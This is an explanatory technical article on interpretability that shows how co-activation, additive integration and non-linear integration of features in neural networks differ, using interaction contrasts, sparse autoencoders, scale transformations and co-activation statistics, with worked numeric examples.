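# Telling co-activation, linear integration and non-linear integration of features apart in neural networks

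## Three ways two features can be related

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and how. Much of the work starts by finding *features*, properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "is about coffee". Two features can be related in three ways. They may occur together in the data more often than they would if they were independent (*co-activation*). The network may add up their effects (*linear integration*), or it may combine them so that the joint effect differs from the sum (*non-linear integration*). For example, text about Starbucks can activate both a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but this doesn't show whether the network represents the company as the sum of the two or as something more.

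### Features, directions and dictionaries

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its layers update this list in turn, each adding its output. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation vector*, and the running list is called the residual stream.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function $z_i$ that assigns a number to every text. "Is about coffee" then has a value for a text whether or not any network computes it. The *linear representation hypothesis* connects such functions to activation vectors. It holds that each feature has a direction $w_i$, and that the vector for a text $x$ is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

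$$h(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, w_i$$

Word arithmetic is the familiar illustration, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text, and that only the last step, from feature values to vector, is linear.

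The word "linear" has caused some confusion. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) associate it with two properties: features combine by addition, and scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. Neither property requires a feature to be a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, and a circular feature can still add to the others. Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing features as a sum from reading each one back as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If at most $k$ features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with $k^2$ when each readout must be a weighted sum, and roughly with $k$ when the decoder may be non-linear.

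*Superposition* means storing more features than the vector has dimensions. The directions cannot then all be at right angles, so a readout along one of them picks up a little of the others (interference). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability $p$. The best linear readout captures only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A better readout of $f_1$ passes $h$ through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This readout is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and $h$ is 0. With the ReLU, superposition therefore loses little information when co-activation is rare. At $p = 0.01$, the readout captures about 99% of the variance.

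Researchers disagree about how much superposition explains about single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. The three relations apply to pairs of neurons as well as pairs of directions, so what follows does not depend on who is right.

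Nobody hands the investigator the directions $w_i$, and the usual tool for estimating them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a learned matrix $U$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU. The result $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but most are zero on any given input. The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat h$, the sum of the columns of $D$, each scaled by its entry in $z$, plus an offset $c$. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while limiting the number or size of the non-zero entries in $z$.

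Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. Many papers call it a feature, but they also use that word for other things: *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. Shi and colleagues use "latent" for the entries of $z$ because the method has not yet established whether a latent matches a feature of the network. For example, an SAE can split one feature among several latents, and a relation between two latents may then reflect the SAE rather than the network.

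An SAE's decoder is a sum by construction, so it describes every activation vector additively, however the network produced it. If star and coffee together yield a vector that is not the sum of the two, the SAE can still reconstruct it by giving Starbucks its own latent. This is the central criticism in *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), and it means that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the underlying features add.

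### Definitions

Let $a$ and $b$ be two features, each on (1) or off (0). They co-activate when

$$P(a,b) > P(a)\,P(b)$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the share of inputs on which both are on. Suppose "is about coffee" is on for 2% of tokens and "is a company name" for 5%. Independence predicts both on 0.1% of tokens. If the count comes to 0.6%, the pair turns up together six times as often as chance would have it.

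The other two relations need a *readout* $y$, some quantity that depends on the features. It may be an activation inside the network, the model's probability for a next word, or a logit, which is the raw score for a next word before the model turns scores into probabilities. Integration is linear when

$$y = c + \alpha a + \beta b$$

so that switching $a$ on changes $y$ by $\alpha$ whatever $b$ is doing. To test for this, write $f(a,b)$ for the value of $y$ in each of the four cases and compute the *interaction contrast*:

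$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The contrast $I$ is the effect of $a$ on $y$ when $b$ is on, minus its effect when $b$ is off. For a weighted sum, the two effects are equal and $I = 0$. Integration is non-linear when $I$ is not zero. For example, if $y$ is 1 with neither feature, 3 with $a$ alone and 2 with $b$ alone, it would be 4 with both if the effects were additive. A measured value of 7 therefore gives $I = +3$, and a value of 2.5 gives $I = -1.5$.

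For on/off features the test is complete, because the formula $y = c + \alpha a + \beta b + I\,ab$ fits any four values exactly. For graded features, the contrast detects interaction between features but not curvature within one of them. For example, the readout $y = a^2 + b$ is curved in $a$ and so is not a weighted sum of the features, but its contrast is zero at every pair of levels because $a$ and $b$ do not interact. With graded features an investigator also has to check the contrast at more than one pair of levels, since it may be zero at some and not at others.

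### Why the relations vary independently

Co-activation is a property of the input distribution. Its definition does not include the function $f$, and the contrast is defined without the probabilities. If the same network is run on coffee-trade newsletters instead of general web text, $P(a,b)$ changes but $f$ does not, because the weights are the same.

All four combinations are therefore possible, and a shop till can illustrate each one. The readout is the bill, in pounds, for an otherwise empty basket, and the figures are invented.

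| Pair | Baskets with both (chance level) | First alone | Second alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread and butter | 15% (6%) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Sandwich and drink, sold as a meal deal | 15% (5%) | 4 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cat litter and a birthday card | 0.5% (0.5%) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kettle and a 10% staff discount card | 0.02% (0.02%) | 30 | 0 | 27 | −3 |

How often two features are active together doesn't show how their effects combine. Shoppers often buy bread and butter together, but the till just adds the prices, which is linear integration. Few people buy a kettle with a staff card, no more than chance predicts, but the card multiplies the kettle's price, which is non-linear integration. Someone who looked for interactions by counting joint purchases would study the bread and butter and miss the kettle and the card.

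A contrast can also depend on what else is in the basket. If the meal deal also required a packet of crisps, the sandwich and drink would have a contrast of zero without crisps and −1 with them. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) defines the contrast for two SAE latents relative to a background set of other latents left in place, then averages over many backgrounds. This average can be near zero because positive and negative contrasts cancel.

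Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the same distinction for language. "Fire" and "hearth" often appear together, but this statistical fact is separate from how a network computes warmth or comfort from them. In another example, of what an interaction might look like, "surprise" with "birthday" gives joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" gives anxiety. No fixed amount of joy assigned to "surprise" fits both cases. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements.

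Measurements suggest that these relations also differ in practice. PolySAE is an SAE whose decoder also contains products of latents, and Koromilas and colleagues compared its learned interaction weights with how often the latents occur together. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a related result for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Pairs of features with similar directions were mostly near-duplicates that fire on the same tokens, whereas pairs that scored high for joint contribution to a neuron also included features with quite different meanings. Both results concern fitted dictionaries, so they show that the statistics differ but don't establish what the underlying network computes.

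Strong co-activation in the data can prevent an investigator from identifying the function, because computing a contrast requires all four cases and some of them may be empty. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are always on together or off together, with $y = 2$ when both are on and $y = 0$ when both are off. Then $y = a + b$, which has a contrast of 0, and $y = 2ab$, which has a contrast of 2, both fit perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states more generally that two response functions can match the same observed distribution but predict different results for an intervention that moves in a direction the data do not cover.

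### Representation and later computation

Whether two features add can be a question about how an activation vector depends on properties of the input, or about how some later quantity depends on features already present in that vector. Either relationship can be additive when the other is not.

The code that stores two features in one dimension shows the first kind of mismatch. The stored value $h = f_1 - f_2$ is 0 with neither feature, 1 with the first alone, −1 with the second alone and 0 with both. Its contrast is $0 - 1 + 1 + 0 = 0$, so the representation is additive. The ReLU changes the four values to 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their contrast is −1, so the features interact after the ReLU.

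For the opposite case, suppose the vector is

$$h = a\,w_{\text{star}} + b\,w_{\text{coffee}} + ab\,w_{\text{Starbucks}}$$

As a function of the two input properties, this vector has a contrast of $w_{\text{Starbucks}}$, which is not zero, so the representation is not linear in those two features. It is linear if we also count the *compound feature*, which is the result of an interaction earlier in the network and has its own direction in the vector. A later layer may only take a weighted sum of these three features. Whether the representation counts as linear therefore depends on which features we count, as Elhage and colleagues say of linear representations generally.

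A non-linear network can also end up with a nearly additive representation. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The vectors for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the vector for the combined picture. A similar comparison using real photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result. These results suggest additivity but don't quite show a zero contrast, because the sum omits the fourth case, a picture with neither object.

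A network can also be wide enough to store a set of feature combinations but too narrow to compute them. Shi and colleagues review a theorem by Adler and Shavit about pairwise ANDs, which are outputs that are on only when both inputs are on (so their contrast is 1). If there is a fixed limit on how many are active at once, a layer can store $d'$ of these outputs in a width of order $\log d'$. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can compute any ordered list of $d'$ of them needs a width of at least order $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$.

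Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear, and interactions can only arise in the parts that are not:

- **MLP activation functions.** An MLP layer, a bank of neurons applied to each token separately, puts weighted sums through a function such as ReLU that bends them or cuts them off.
- **Gating.** In many recent models each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same vector, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, write as gate × up.
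- **Attention.** The score that governs how much one token draws on another is a product of two vectors, one from each token, and each is itself a sum of features, as nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, writes out.
- **Normalisation.** Before most steps the model divides the activation vector by a measure of its overall size, so the scale of each feature depends on all the others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Any interaction between features within the neuron therefore affects only the size of its activation.

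### What depends on the answer

Researchers often treat the effects of features as additive. They explain an output by listing the active features, or they use a circuit, a diagram of which features influence which, to assign each feature a share of the result. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activation vector to change the model's behaviour, often testing directions one at a time and then applying several together. In each case, interactions between features can make their combined effect differ from the sum of their separate effects.

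How well a weighted sum of feature effects predicts a model's behaviour varies a great deal. Ma and colleagues removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and fitted a weighted sum to the model's behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left a median of about 2% of the variance unexplained, so additivity was a good approximation there. They then switched combinations of 16 published steering directions on and off in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 exam-style questions. The weighted sum left about 64% of the variance unexplained on combinations it had not seen, and adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%.

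## What sums and products of features look like

Suppose a readout depends on two on/off features as $y = 2a + 3b$. It is 0 with neither feature, 2 with $a$ alone, 3 with $b$ alone and 5 with both, so the interaction contrast is $5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$. Now add a product:

$$y = 2a + 3b + 4ab$$

Only the value with both features changes. It is now 9, and the contrast is 4. Grouping the terms that contain $a$ makes the role of the product easier to see:

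$$y = (2 + 4b)\,a + 3b$$

Switching $a$ on raises $y$ by 2 when $b$ is off and by 6 when $b$ is on. Switching $b$ on raises $y$ by 3 when $a$ is off and by 7 when $a$ is on. Each feature therefore changes the effect of the other, and the four values of $y$ don't show which one to call the modifier. People usually decide that from what they know about the features. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) give the example of a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with a lower risk of Parkinson's disease in men but not in women. The same numbers support saying that sex changes the effect of coffee or that coffee changes the effect of sex, but only the first sounds natural.

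### Every function of two on/off features

The general formula $y = c + \alpha a + \beta b + I\,ab$, in which $I$ is the contrast, covers every function of two on/off features. The basic logical operations are examples (XOR is on when exactly one of its inputs is on):

| Function | Formula | Neither | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | $ab$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
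| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The sign of the contrast depends on which state of a feature we call "on". If we replace $b$ by its opposite, $b' = 1 - b$, then $ab$ becomes $a - ab'$, and the contrast flips from 1 to −1 although the function is the same. An SAE latent has an obvious off state, zero, but a property such as formal versus informal doesn't, so when a feature is of the second kind, the size of the contrast means more than its sign.

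Any of these functions can be written with a product term, so a non-zero contrast is not evidence that the network multiplies anything. For example, a single ReLU neuron can compute $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which uses only addition and a cutoff at zero but gives exactly the values of AND for on/off inputs. On/off data can therefore show that features interact, but not what form the interaction takes.

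### Graded values separate the forms

Many features vary by degree, and intermediate values can distinguish functions that agree when each feature is fully on or fully off. The product $ab$, the minimum of $a$ and $b$, and the threshold function $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ all match AND when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. At $a = b = 0.5$, they equal 0.25, 0.5 and 0.

It also helps to see where in the range the interaction sits. Split each feature's range at 0.5 and compute a separate contrast for each of the four combinations of halves. For instance, "both low" compares the values 0 and 0.5 of each feature. The four contrasts always sum to the contrast at the corners, which is 1 for all of these functions, but they divide it up differently:

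| Function | Both low | $a$ high, $b$ low | $a$ low, $b$ high | Both high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If both features were weak on every available input, an investigator would find no interaction in the threshold function and the strongest interaction in the minimum.

The forms also require different network components, so knowing the form narrows down where in the network to look. The threshold function needs one ReLU neuron. The minimum equals $a - \max(0, a - b)$, so it needs one ReLU neuron and a path that carries $a$ past that neuron. An exact product needs a part of the network that multiplies, such as gating, though several ReLU neurons can approximate the product.

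### Saturation, gain control and suppression

Other common shapes have negative contrasts. All the functions below agree with the running example when at most one feature is on and differ when both are on.

| Shape | Formula | Neither | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | $2a + 3b$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Saturation | $\min(4,\ 2a + 3b)$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
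| Gain control | $(4a + 6b)/(1 + a + b)$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| Suppression | $2a + 3b - 3ab$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

In saturation, the features' effects add until the readout reaches a ceiling. In gain control, which neuroscientists call divisive normalisation, the total activity divides the response, so each feature weakens the other's effect. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, describe a version in which the combined activity of a population of neurons divides the activity of each one. The two shapes are hard to tell apart from on/off data but easy to tell apart at half strength. With $a = b = 0.5$, both formulas give 2.5. The saturating readout is still below its ceiling, so its contrast is 0, whereas the contrast under gain control is −0.83.

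Suppression here means that the response to both features is smaller than the response to the stronger one alone. This is different from a feature having a negative weight. In $y = 2a - 3b$, switching $b$ on always lowers $y$ by 3 and the contrast is 0, at least until the readout passes through a ReLU.

### Additive on one scale, multiplicative on another

The exponential function turns sums into products:

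$$e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$$

This matters for language models because they turn logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and then dividing by the total. The difference between the logits of two candidate words is the logarithm of the odds between them, so effects that add in logits multiply in odds. Suppose $y = 2a + 3b$ is such a difference, and for simplicity that only these two words are possible:

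| Readout | Neither | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Odds | 1 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 148.4 | 121.9 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.34 |

The same network on the same inputs can show no interaction, a large positive one or a negative one, depending on the scale used to measure the output. On the probability scale, the sign also depends on the starting point. If the logit difference starts at −6 instead of 0, the four probabilities are 0.002, 0.018, 0.047 and 0.269, and the contrast is about +0.21. The sign changes because the probability curve bends upwards from a low baseline and flattens out near 1.

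In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan show how the choice of scale can reverse a practical conclusion. They simulated a company that offers mentoring to stop remote and on-site employees from quitting. Mentoring lowered the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. It worked much better on site when measured in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but better remotely when measured as a relative reduction (76% against 30%) or in logits. All three descriptions are correct. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. If it thinks the high rate on site is temporary, logits are more useful.

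Rohrer and Arslan report that psychologists tend to interpret the interaction coefficient of a logistic regression, which is on the logit scale, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities. They advise stating the assumed scale, justifying it by the question at hand, and reporting the result on every defensible scale.

### Which interactions a change of scale removes

Statisticians call an interaction *removable* if some monotonic transformation of the readout makes the effects additive. A monotonic transformation may stretch and squeeze the scale but must preserve the order of the values.

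The interaction in the running example is removable. Adding 1.5 to the readout makes it factorise:

$$y + 1.5 = 2a + 3b + 4ab + 1.5 = (4a + 3)(b + 0.5)$$

The logarithm of $y + 1.5$ is therefore a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, so its contrast is zero. With on/off features, switching $a$ on multiplies $y + 1.5$ by 7/3 whether $b$ is on or off.

Finding such a scale is weak evidence that the network uses it. For a table of four values, one always exists if each feature changes the readout in the same direction whether the other feature is on or off. No monotonic transformation can remove a reversal of direction, since that would require changing the order of the values. XOR has a reversal because switching $a$ on raises the output when $b$ is off and lowers it when $b$ is on. The suppression example also has one, since $a$ adds 2 without $b$ and subtracts 1 with it. AND and OR fall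 on the boundary because each feature has no effect when the other is off (AND) or on (OR).

These results long predate interpretability. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, trace them to work on measurement theory by Luce and Tukey (1964) and Krantz and Tversky (1971). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, applied the point to memory research. Loftus considered a hypothetical experiment in which people forget faster in one condition than in another, as measured by the probability of a correct answer, and asked what this implies about the quality of the stored information. The interaction survived under two plausible curves relating quality to probability, vanished under a third and reversed under a fourth. Cressie (1978), in *Removing nonadditivity from two-way tables with one observation per cell*, gave a graphical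 procedure for finding a transformation that makes the effects additive.

Psychologists mostly ignored the warning. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found that a change of scale could remove all but four. When they gave an example of a removable interaction to 100 people, mainly psychology students and academic staff, only four recognised the problem.

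Berrington de González and Cox point out that counting only reversals would discard important interactions, and that a transformation is not worth having if nobody can interpret the new scale. In a lung cancer study they discuss, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure alone by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Additive effects would give 30.9 and multiplicative effects 221.3. The observed figure was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one. The figures alone were not enough to determine which scale was biologically right. But the additive scale was the useful one for deciding whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking, because it measures extra cases of cancer.

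Loftus notes that experimenters can avoid the difficulty by converting their data if they know the exact function relating the measured quantity to the one of interest. Language models have this advantage over human memory at their last step, where the function from logits to probabilities is known exactly. Researchers can therefore test additivity in logits directly instead of inferring it from probabilities. But the conversion covers only that step, so a contrast measured in logits doesn't show whether the effects added in an earlier layer.

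### Linear and non-linear fusion of the senses

Neuroscientists have studied the same distinction in how animals combine sight and sound, a process they call *fusion*. *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time* (Anil, Goodman and Ghosh, 2025) describes linear fusion as adding the channels and non-linear fusion as combining them with a non-linear function.

Ghosh and Butler describe how Meredith and Stein tested additivity in neurons of the cat's midbrain in 1986. Meredith and Stein added a neuron's firing rate for a sound to its rate for a light and compared the total with its rate for both together. Very few neurons matched the sum exactly. However, the test ignores the resting rate, which is the rate with neither stimulus, so it can show an interaction where there isn't one. Suppose a neuron fires 2 times a second at rest, 5 with the sound, 6 with the light and 9 with both.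 The contrast is $9 - 5 - 6 + 2 = 0$, but the two single responses add up to 11, so the neuron would count as 18% below additive. Subtracting the resting rate from each measurement first avoids this.

Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, designed a task that a sum cannot solve. An observer receives a series of left and right signals in two channels and must report the correct direction. Each channel contains equally many lefts and rights, so neither carries any information by itself. The information is in the moments when both channels signal the correct direction at once. A linear observer gives two simultaneous "left" signals the same weight as two separate ones, so the lefts and rights cancel. A non-linear observer can give the simultaneous pair more weight.

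Among simulated networks of spiking neurons trained on the coincidence task, those in which the channels met only at a linear output stayed at chance, with 50.4% correct, while those with a non-linear layer that received both channels reached 96.0%. On a classical task, where the correct answer is the direction with more evidence, all the designs scored between 93% and 94%. Success on the coincidence task therefore rules out a sum, but success on the classical task gives no information about how an observer combines the channels.

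Ghosh and colleagues also derived the best rule for a more natural task, in which a predator has to detect prey that gives itself away only now and then. At each moment the observer counts the channels $x$ that point in a given direction and converts the count into evidence:

$$s(x) = \log(1 + k e^{cx})$$

The constants $k$ and $c$ depend on the task. With the illustrative values $k = 0.01$ and $c = 3$, one channel gives 0.18 and two together give 1.62, nine times as much. With many channels, the curve approaches a threshold function, in which weak agreement contributes nothing and strong agreement contributes in proportion. As signals become more frequent, the best rule approaches a plain sum. Over 2,836 versions of the task that were neither trivial nor hopeless, the non-linear rule had a median advantage of only 0.73 percentage points, but the largest was 13.7.

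In small networks trained on the two-channel tasks that needed an interaction, units with a ReLU, a sigmoid or the curve above performed equally well. As with on/off data, good performance therefore showed that there was an interaction but didn't identify the function. Animals don't always need an interaction. Ghosh and Butler report that an additive model described both the behaviour and the neural activity of mice that had learned to locate sights and sounds.

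### Three candidate examples from language

The examples people use to explain feature interactions in language models are mostly hypotheses, and each needs its own measurement.

The additive hypothesis is that the activation vector for "yellow shovel" is the sum of a "yellow" part and a "shovel" part. We can test this by putting each of "yellow shovel", "yellow bucket", "red shovel" and "red bucket" into the same sentence and computing v(yellow shovel) − v(yellow bucket) − v(red shovel) + v(red bucket), where v is the phrase's activation vector. Anything that depends only on the colour or only on the object cancels, which leaves what is specific to the pairing. Judging whether this remainder is large requires a baseline, such as how much the vector changes when the sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.

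*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports evidence of addition for a similar phrase. In embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was nearly as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. But high similarity doesn't rule out an interaction, because even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is about 31% of its length.

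With many words instead of two, the contrast becomes a table of what remains after fitting one effect per row and one per column. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses this to separate what a model represents about the word "walk" in general, about verbs in general, and about "walk" specifically as a verb. It validates the measure on an artificial language in which the experimenters set the strength of each effect, including zero.

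**Surprise with birthday or diagnosis.** In Claflin's example, a surprise birthday brings joy and a surprise diagnosis brings anxiety. A sum predicts both outcomes equally well if birthdays are happy and diagnoses worrying without any surprise. Testing for an interaction therefore also requires an expected birthday and an expected diagnosis. A suitable readout is the logit of a happy next word minus that of an anxious one. Suppose this difference is +1 for the expected birthday and +3 for the surprising one, but −1 for the expected diagnosis and −3 for the surprising one. Surprise then adds 2 for the birthday and subtracts 2 for the diagnosis, and no change of scale could remove that reversal. If surprise made the birthday happier but left the diagnosis unchanged, the interaction would be on the boundary, like AND. Claflin's other example, "late" with "party" (fashionable) or with "meeting"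 (a problem), needs the same four cases.

Koromilas and colleagues propose that the features for "star" and "coffee" together yield a compound feature for the brand Starbucks. An investigator could test this by subtracting the additive prediction and checking whether the remainder points more towards "Starbucks" than towards other companies. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) describes a similar test on vision models that saw pictures of words, using pairs such as "input" and "sound", which together suggest "microphone". The researchers subtracted the sum of the two single-word vectors from the vector for the pair, then compared the remainder with the target and seven competitors. In all thirteen pretrained models, the remainder pointed neither significantly more nor significantly less towards the target than towards the competitors, though this doesn't establish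 that the pair's vector equals the sum.

Text that activates both the star and coffee features is also ambiguous. It might contain the company's name, or it might describe drinking coffee under the stars. If only the name produces the extra component, the interaction depends on more than both features being active. Finding out would take many examples of both kinds of text, and those without the company may be rare.

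## Measuring co-activation and finding its cause

An investigator who suspects that the "star" and "coffee" features are related can start by counting how often both are active on the same text. This requires only a record of activations, so it is practical for every pair of latents in an SAE. Explaining a high count is harder, because the cause may lie in the text, the network or the SAE.

### Counting joint activity

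Researchers first have to decide when a latent counts as active and how much text to check for co-activation. Very small activations may be noise, so researchers often set a threshold above zero. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a threshold of 1.5 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, and treated two latents as co-active if both passed it on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a threshold of 1 for an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, and treated two latents as co-active if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

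Counting co-activation by token shows which latents make up a single activation vector, while counting by block mostly shows which topics go together. In a match report, for example, a latent for football clubs and a latent for scores may both fire often, but rarely on the same token. Long blocks also limit how far co-activation can exceed chance. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens is active in 92% of 256-token blocks, so a second latent that always fired in the same blocks would be co-active with it only 1.08 times as often as chance predicts.

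Suppose two features have these counts over 1,000 tokens:

| | $b$ on | $b$ off | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ on | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| $a$ off | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each feature is on for 10% of tokens, so independence predicts 10 joint firings, and there are 80. *Lift* is the ratio of the two, here 8. *Pointwise mutual information* is the base-2 logarithm of the lift, here 3 bits. *Phi* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two on/off variables:

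$$\phi = \frac{80 \times 880 - 20 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} \approx 0.78$$

*Mutual information* uses all four cells. It takes the logarithm of observed over expected in each cell and averages these, weighted by the share of tokens in the cell:

$$MI = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} \approx 0.26 \text{ bits}$$

The normalised version divides this by the entropy of the features, the uncertainty about whether each one is on. Each feature has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the normalised value is 0.55.

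These measures can rank pairs differently. Suppose "is about an animal" is on for 100 of the 1,000 tokens and "is about a dog" is on for 10 of those 100. The table compares this pair with the one above and adds two measures. The Jaccard score is the number of tokens on which both features are on, divided by the number on which at least one is on. The overlap coefficient divides the same joint count by the number of tokens on which the rarer feature is on.

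| Measure | $a$ and $b$ | Dog and animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | 8 | 10 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Phi | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 1 |

Lift and overlap rank the dog and animal pair ahead, while phi, Jaccard and normalised mutual information rank it far behind, because most animal tokens are not about dogs. When the features differ in frequency, normalised mutual information also depends on the divisor. It is 0.12 when divided by the average of the two entropies, but 0.42 when divided by the smaller one.

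Li and colleagues compared five measures of co-activation, including phi, Jaccard, overlap and simple matching. Simple matching is the share of cases in which two latents agree, including those where both are off. It works poorly for sparse latents counted by token, since two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens would score 0.98. Phi gave the closest match between co-activation and the directions of the latents. This makes phi a good predictor of geometry, but not necessarily the best measure of co-activation.

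To estimate how often two features would co-activate by chance, an investigator can shuffle one feature's values across tokens and count again. This keeps each feature's frequency but breaks the token-by-token pairing between them. In the example above, the shuffled counts would centre on 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so chance does not explain the observed count of 80.

Lift is less reliable for rare latents, because a single chance overlap can make it very large. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If every latent fired independently on 10 of a million tokens, about 13,000 pairs would fire together at least once, and each of those pairs would have a lift of 10,000 or more. Requiring a minimum number of joint firings removes most of them.

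Clarke and colleagues compared how often latents fired together with the product of their separate frequencies, which is the rate expected by chance. Most latents were roughly independent, but the spread was wider than chance predicts. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and a small fraction of latents formed clusters that fired together more often. In GPT-2 Small, the clusters became smaller as the number of latents rose from 768 to 49,152, so part of the co-activation depended on how finely the SAE split features. In Gemma 2 2B, many latents fired together on the marker that opens every text, which produced strong but meaningless links until the researchers excluded such markers.

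### Causes in the text and the network

A high score that survives shuffling still has several possible causes:

| Cause | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Both features belong to the same topic | Count again within each topic |
| One feature implies the other | See whether the narrower one ever occurs alone |
| Something earlier drives both | Count again with the suspected cause held fixed |
| The latents have overlapping encoder directions | Compare the directions and feed them to the SAE one at a time |
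| Training distorted the latents | Compare them with classifiers trained on labelled examples, and with SAEs of other sizes |

Topics alone can reproduce the first count table almost exactly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tokens come from astronomy articles, where $a$ and $b$ each fire on 90% of tokens, independently of each other. In the other 900 tokens, each fires on one token in 90, also independently. We would expect both to fire on about 81 tokens, each to fire alone on about 19, and neither to fire on about 881. Within each of the two groups of tokens, the lift is 1.

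If the texts have no topic labels, the investigator can shuffle a feature's values within each document instead of across the whole collection. This preserves any association that comes from the two features appearing in the same documents. Any co-activation above this shuffled baseline must come from something more local than a document's topic.

Hierarchy produces a different co-activation pattern. Every dog is an animal, so the cell for "dog without animal" is empty. The conditional probabilities are also asymmetric, since all dog tokens are animal tokens but only 10% of animal tokens are dog tokens. Because of the empty cell, natural text cannot provide all four cases needed for an interaction contrast.

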